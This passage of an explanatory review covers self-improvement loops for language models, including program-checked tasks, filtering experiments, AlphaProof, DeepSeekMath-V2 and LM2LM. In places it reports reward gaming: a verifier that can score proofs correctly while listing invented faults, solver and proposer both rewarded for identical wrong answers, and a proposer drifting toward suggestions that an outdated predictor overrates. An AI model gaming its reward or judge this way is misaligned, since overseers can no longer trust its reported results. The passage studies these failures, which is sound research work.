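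The task determines how often the model's most common answer is right and whether the model can detect when it is wrong. A program generated the Knights and Knaves puzzles, which Qi and colleagues chose partly to avoid questions the models had already seen. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 are older than Qwen3, so contamination may have affected He and colleagues' results.

The number of questions clearly affects majority-vote training, but researchers have tested this on few language models. Developers could label only the questions that need it most. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a strategy that used the true answers to identify such questions substantially reduced collapse. Without those answers, a developer would have to guess which of the model's confident answers were wrong.

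## Program execution, proof checking and the filtering of tasks

If the question is what a program prints, running the program shows which answers are wrong. For example, a model can write a line of Python that adds up the digits of 7 to the power of 20 without knowing the result, and the interpreter returns 76. This answer is an external signal because it came from outside the model, even though nobody labelled it.

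People had to design Python and write its interpreter only once, and the interpreter can then check any number of answers. Unlike a majority vote, it will still return 76 if the model starts making a new mistake.

Running code seldom supplies new facts about the world. The result follows from the program and the rules of Python, which the model mostly learned in pretraining, so the interpreter mainly does computation that the model might get wrong. Checking code by running it is also only as reliable as the tests, which was a weakness in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, where the model wrote its own.

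In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank signals, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that self-improvement has been stronger where the signal ranks higher. This pattern is plausible, but the papers also differ in other ways. Most tasks that a program can check are in mathematics and code, where models also get a lot of training before self-improvement begins.

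### Absolute Zero: three tasks from one program

*Absolute Zero* builds every task from a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program counts the vowels in a word, the input is "banana" and the output is 3. The solver can face three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** it sees the program and "banana", and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the number 3, and finds an input that produces it. "Potato" is as good as "banana", so Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares the outputs.
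- **Induction:** it sees several words with their vowel counts and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests the result on further words that the solver hasn't seen.

For the first two kinds, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python computes the output. For induction, the proposer takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and the description. The system discards a program if it crashes, returns nothing, uses packages that could harm the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. The only example supplied at the start was a function that returns its input unchanged, and the developers say the model could have started without it.

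The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

reward = 1 − success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds

A task scores 0.875 if the solver gets it right in one of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it gets it right in six. The proposer's prompt also includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in programming practised only on code but improved more in mathematics (from 23.9% to 39.1%) than in programming (from 56.6% to 61.6%). Larger versions of the model gained more, with the average over both subjects rising by 5.7 points for the 3B version and 13.2 points for the 14B version. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points. As in other experiments with Qwen2.5, some of the gain in mathematics may come from recall or better formatting.

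The developers also removed parts of the system, using the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer doesn't see earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| Proposer never trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

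Training the proposer added only 1.4 points, so an untrained proposer gave 80% of the gain. Task variety mattered more, since deduction tasks alone gave half the gain and hiding the earlier tasks lowered the score by 3 points.

### Separating the filter from the reward

In Absolute Zero, Python both filters the tasks and marks the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied these two functions separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs it had written itself. The filter admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice; without the filter, anything in a readable format could enter.

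The solver made 16 attempts at each task. It was rewarded either for matching Python's output or according to the share of its attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward rose with the solver's failure rate, which the researchers measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had predicted.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one output, a whole number. The table shows final accuracy. The untrained model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

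| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own prediction | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own prediction | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own prediction | 0.007 | 0.18 |

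On Python, the filter decided the outcome under every reward. Once it was on, marking answers by the true output added only 0.04.

Without it, the solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time. Within about 200 steps, their attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong. The solvers rewarded for the true output failed because many of the programs had no single true output. A program that prints an unordered set of words, for example, can print them in a different order on each run.

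The small language doesn't allow such programs, and only the runs rewarded for agreement collapsed in it. The other two unfiltered runs didn't clearly improve either. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04. The score of 0.58 without a filter is therefore hardly distinguishable from the scores of 0.60 to 0.63 with one.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, but their results support this only for runs of up to 700 steps, the longest they tried. The most stable majority-vote runs by He and colleagues collapsed at around 1,000 steps, even though they used ordinary mathematics problems, where ambiguous tasks were not the issue. A filter may delay that kind of collapse without preventing it.

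The filter is also an external signal. Even when both rewards came from the model, Python ran every proposed program twice to check whether the task had a definite answer. This check supplied at most one bit per task, and the answer itself was not used in the reward. On Python tasks, that bit mattered far more than the answers did. The stable runs therefore don't show that a model can train safely on its own judgement alone.

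### When a better-informed proposer makes things worse

Without the filter, and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer learned from true outputs than when it relied on its own predictions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a proposer that learns from true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can more easily settle on one answer, right or wrong.

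The rewards may offer a simpler explanation. The informed proposer gets the most reward when all the solver's answers are truly wrong, and the solver gets the most when all its answers agree. Both therefore get full reward on a task where the solver gives the same wrong answer every time, so training can push them towards such tasks. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

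The finding is also limited. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there, and in the small language the informed proposer led to a better final score (0.38 against 0.18). With the filter on, an informed proposer did no harm in either setting.

### Letting a few bad tasks through

In the version where both rewards came from the model, Pu and colleagues then let each program that failed the check enter training with a fixed probability. At 5%, accuracy on new problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the reward became much less reliable, as the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44.

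Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of problem did not show this drop, and at 40% it was still slightly above its starting value (0.329 against 0.313).

In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of the failing programs. This had no visible effect until step 400, but by step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, a 5% leak did much more damage when it began later. Runs may vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds mean little. But no leak improved the results, so these runs provide no evidence for loosening the filter to get more variety.

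Training seems to tolerate errors better when the tasks are fixed. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a checker that was wrong up to 15% of the time still produced most of the benefit of a perfect one. In self-play, a bad task can also lead the proposer to write more like it.

But a strict filter doesn't guarantee enough useful tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified, mostly because the rest no longer suited the solver's level. The model then practised on old tasks until it stopped improving. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which would bring back one of the inputs that self-play is meant to replace.

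### A correct reward and a falling score

Accuracy can also fall when people supply the problems and a program marks every answer. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems from public benchmarks, rewarding each answer only if it passed when run. In one 200-step run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero.

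That curve comes from a single run and is much more dramatic than the main results, which cover ten rounds of 20 steps. Each round starts from the previous round's model. Lin compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler method that doesn't compare attempts at the same question. The table shows the 7B model's average success rates over five runs.

| Method | Peak within a round | End of a round | After all ten rounds |
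|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 34.3 | 16.6 | 11.8 |
| GRPO | 36.9 | 20.4 | 20.7 |

GRPO lost almost as much within each round but kept more of its progress from one round to the next. Both methods finished below the untrained model's score of 25.0%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports that the 7B model, after five rounds of ordinary training, scored 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another.

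Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which early training strengthens useful habits and further training narrows the model to a few brittle ones. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. The reward is unlikely to be responsible, because DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly over a much longer run with the same kind of reward. A small set of problems doesn't always cause a fall either, since scores kept rising in the one-question experiment by Wang and colleagues. The details of the training method probably matter most. A penalty for drifting from a reference model didn't help, and in a shorter experiment the model did worse with the penalty than without it.

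Unlike in training collapse, the reward here measured accuracy, so it fell when accuracy did, and the drop was visible in the training log. Lin used this to stop rounds early. Each new round started from the previous round's best checkpoint and ran for three more steps than that round had taken to reach its peak. With REINFORCE, this raised the final score to 22.2% over three runs. When Lin combined the rule with GRPO, one of three runs still fell to zero in its last round.

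### Proof checking in AlphaProof

Running a program can show that it gives the right output for particular inputs, but not for every possible input. A proof checker can establish that a general statement is true. In Lean, the most widely used system in recent AI work, a person or model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms.

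*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained using Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests proof steps and estimates how much work remains, and a search procedure explores the most promising steps. Each step lowers the reward by one point, so shorter proofs receive higher rewards.

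AlphaProof's self-improvement happened in its main training stage, when it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. A language model had produced these statements by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language. A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or refute it even though an answer key for the original problem would have been wrong for it.

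For the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran a second self-improvement loop. A generator wrote variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and the system trained on them before returning to the target. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two competition sets that the researchers kept out of training. A TPU is Google's AI chip.

| Computing per problem | International Mathematical Olympiad | Putnam competition |
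|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The results in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search, for an extra 15 to 17 points. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score.

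AlphaProof is good evidence that a model can improve for a long time on its own attempts when the check is sound. Its accuracy on new problems rose throughout the main training stage, which used about 80,000 TPU-days. Lean replaced the people who would have marked the proofs, but most of the other human inputs remained. AlphaProof needed pretraining on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib (a library of formal mathematics written by people), and the original million problems. Experts also translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

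### Learning to judge proofs without a checker

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to do the marking instead. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to predict these scores:

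reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there. The researchers had experts rate the verifier's reports as well, and trained a second model to check whether the listed faults were real. After they added its ratings to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model.

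The proof-writer then trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and 24% of its reward depended on the accuracy of that assessment. It could therefore earn more reward by correctly reporting a flaw than by falsely claiming success.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. In the last two rounds, the researchers replaced the experts with the verifier, which examined each proof many times. A proof got the lower score if the verifier found a fault and most further checks confirmed it. If the verifier found no real fault, the proof got full marks. The researchers then trained the verifier on these labels.

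The last two rounds are the part of DeepSeekMath-V2 closest to a closed loop, since models wrote the proofs, marked them and labelled the new training data. But people set the marking standard, through the scoring rules and the experts' earlier scores. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but not how much these rounds added to the final result.

Human experts confirmed that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The model used far more computation than a contestant could, starting with 64 proofs per problem and checking each 64 times. A trained judge can evidently support very good mathematics but, unlike Lean, can't guarantee that a proof it accepts is correct.

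### A Lean proof without a training loop

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The developers of Lean and Mathlib confirmed it the next day.

*“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a report on the Chinese site ScienceNet (科学网), lists the four conditions that the proof was checked against. The code had to state the Riemann hypothesis correctly, using Mathlib's own definition. It had to compile, which dozens of researchers confirmed independently. Two separate tools had to show that the theorem it proved was the same as the one in Mathlib. Finally, several independent checkers had to accept the logic. The first and third conditions are needed because a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

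MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) shows how far checking can now scale. It describes a mathematician who guided the search, with Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument, but it doesn't document self-improvement, in which a model would train on its own checked attempts. Lean certified the proof, and a developer could use such verdicts as rewards, but certification alone doesn't change a model's weights.

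### How often a loop needs a real measurement

Lean and Python can check every attempt because each check takes little compute. When the task is to improve a language model, checking an attempt can require training a model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run with a 486-million-parameter model takes about 45 GPU-hours. A modest course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 such runs and cost more than $16 million.

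Their system, LM2LM, replaces most of these runs with predictions. It trains a proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, to suggest changes to the design or training of small language models:

1. The researchers carry out 100 real training runs and record the results.
2. The proposer suggests changes, and GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, reads the records and predicts how much each change would help. The prediction supplies most of the reward, with adjustments for invalid, repeated and unusual suggestions.
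3. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers test some of the suggestions with the highest predictions in real training runs and add the results to the records.

By step 96, LM2LM had used 200 real runs. The table shows how well several proposers' suggestions did in real runs on new tasks. The gains are improvements in how well autoregressive models predict text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

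| Proposer | Average gain | Suggestions that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
| LM2LM | 17.1 | 39.2% |

LM2LM also did best on diffusion models, a different type of language model, and on a model family left out of training. Its suggestions were better than those of GPT-6-sol, the model that supplied its rewards, which is another case of a judge recognising better answers than it usually writes. But GPT-6-sol is also a stronger outside model, so LM2LM doesn't rely on real measurements alone. Nor is it a full self-improvement loop yet, because its suggestions improved other models and weren't used to retrain the proposer.

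The most informative experiment kept the predictor's first 100 records fixed. At step 16, the predictor put pairs of suggestions in the right order 72% of the time. By step 128, this had fallen to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the proposer had moved towards suggestions that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor expected a change to the optimiser, the rule that updates a model's weights, to help a small model called NanoChat, but it did harm in a real run. With fixed records, NanoChat suggestions grew from 30% of the total to 79% by step 64. In LM2LM, their share fell to 8% after the first round of real tests revealed the mistake.

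With regular tests, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The proposer wrote roughly 24,600 suggestions in 96 steps, and the researchers tested about 100 of them, or one in 250. In this setting, the loop needed outside measurement, but only for a small fraction of the suggestions.

The choice of what to measure also mattered. With 200 real runs in each case, the average gain was 17.1 when the later runs tested the highest-rated suggestions, 14.8 when Lin and colleagues added 100 random records at the start, and 10.8 when they tested a random sample of the proposer's current suggestions. Errors in high ratings do the most damage, because training is about to reinforce those suggestions.

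The right rate of checking depends on the resources each check requires and on how quickly the model moves away from the predictor's training data, so one in 250 is not a general rule. The fixed predictor was reliable at step 16, and its overestimates rose sharply only after step 64, so a developer who tested it once, early in training, would have had no reason to distrust it.
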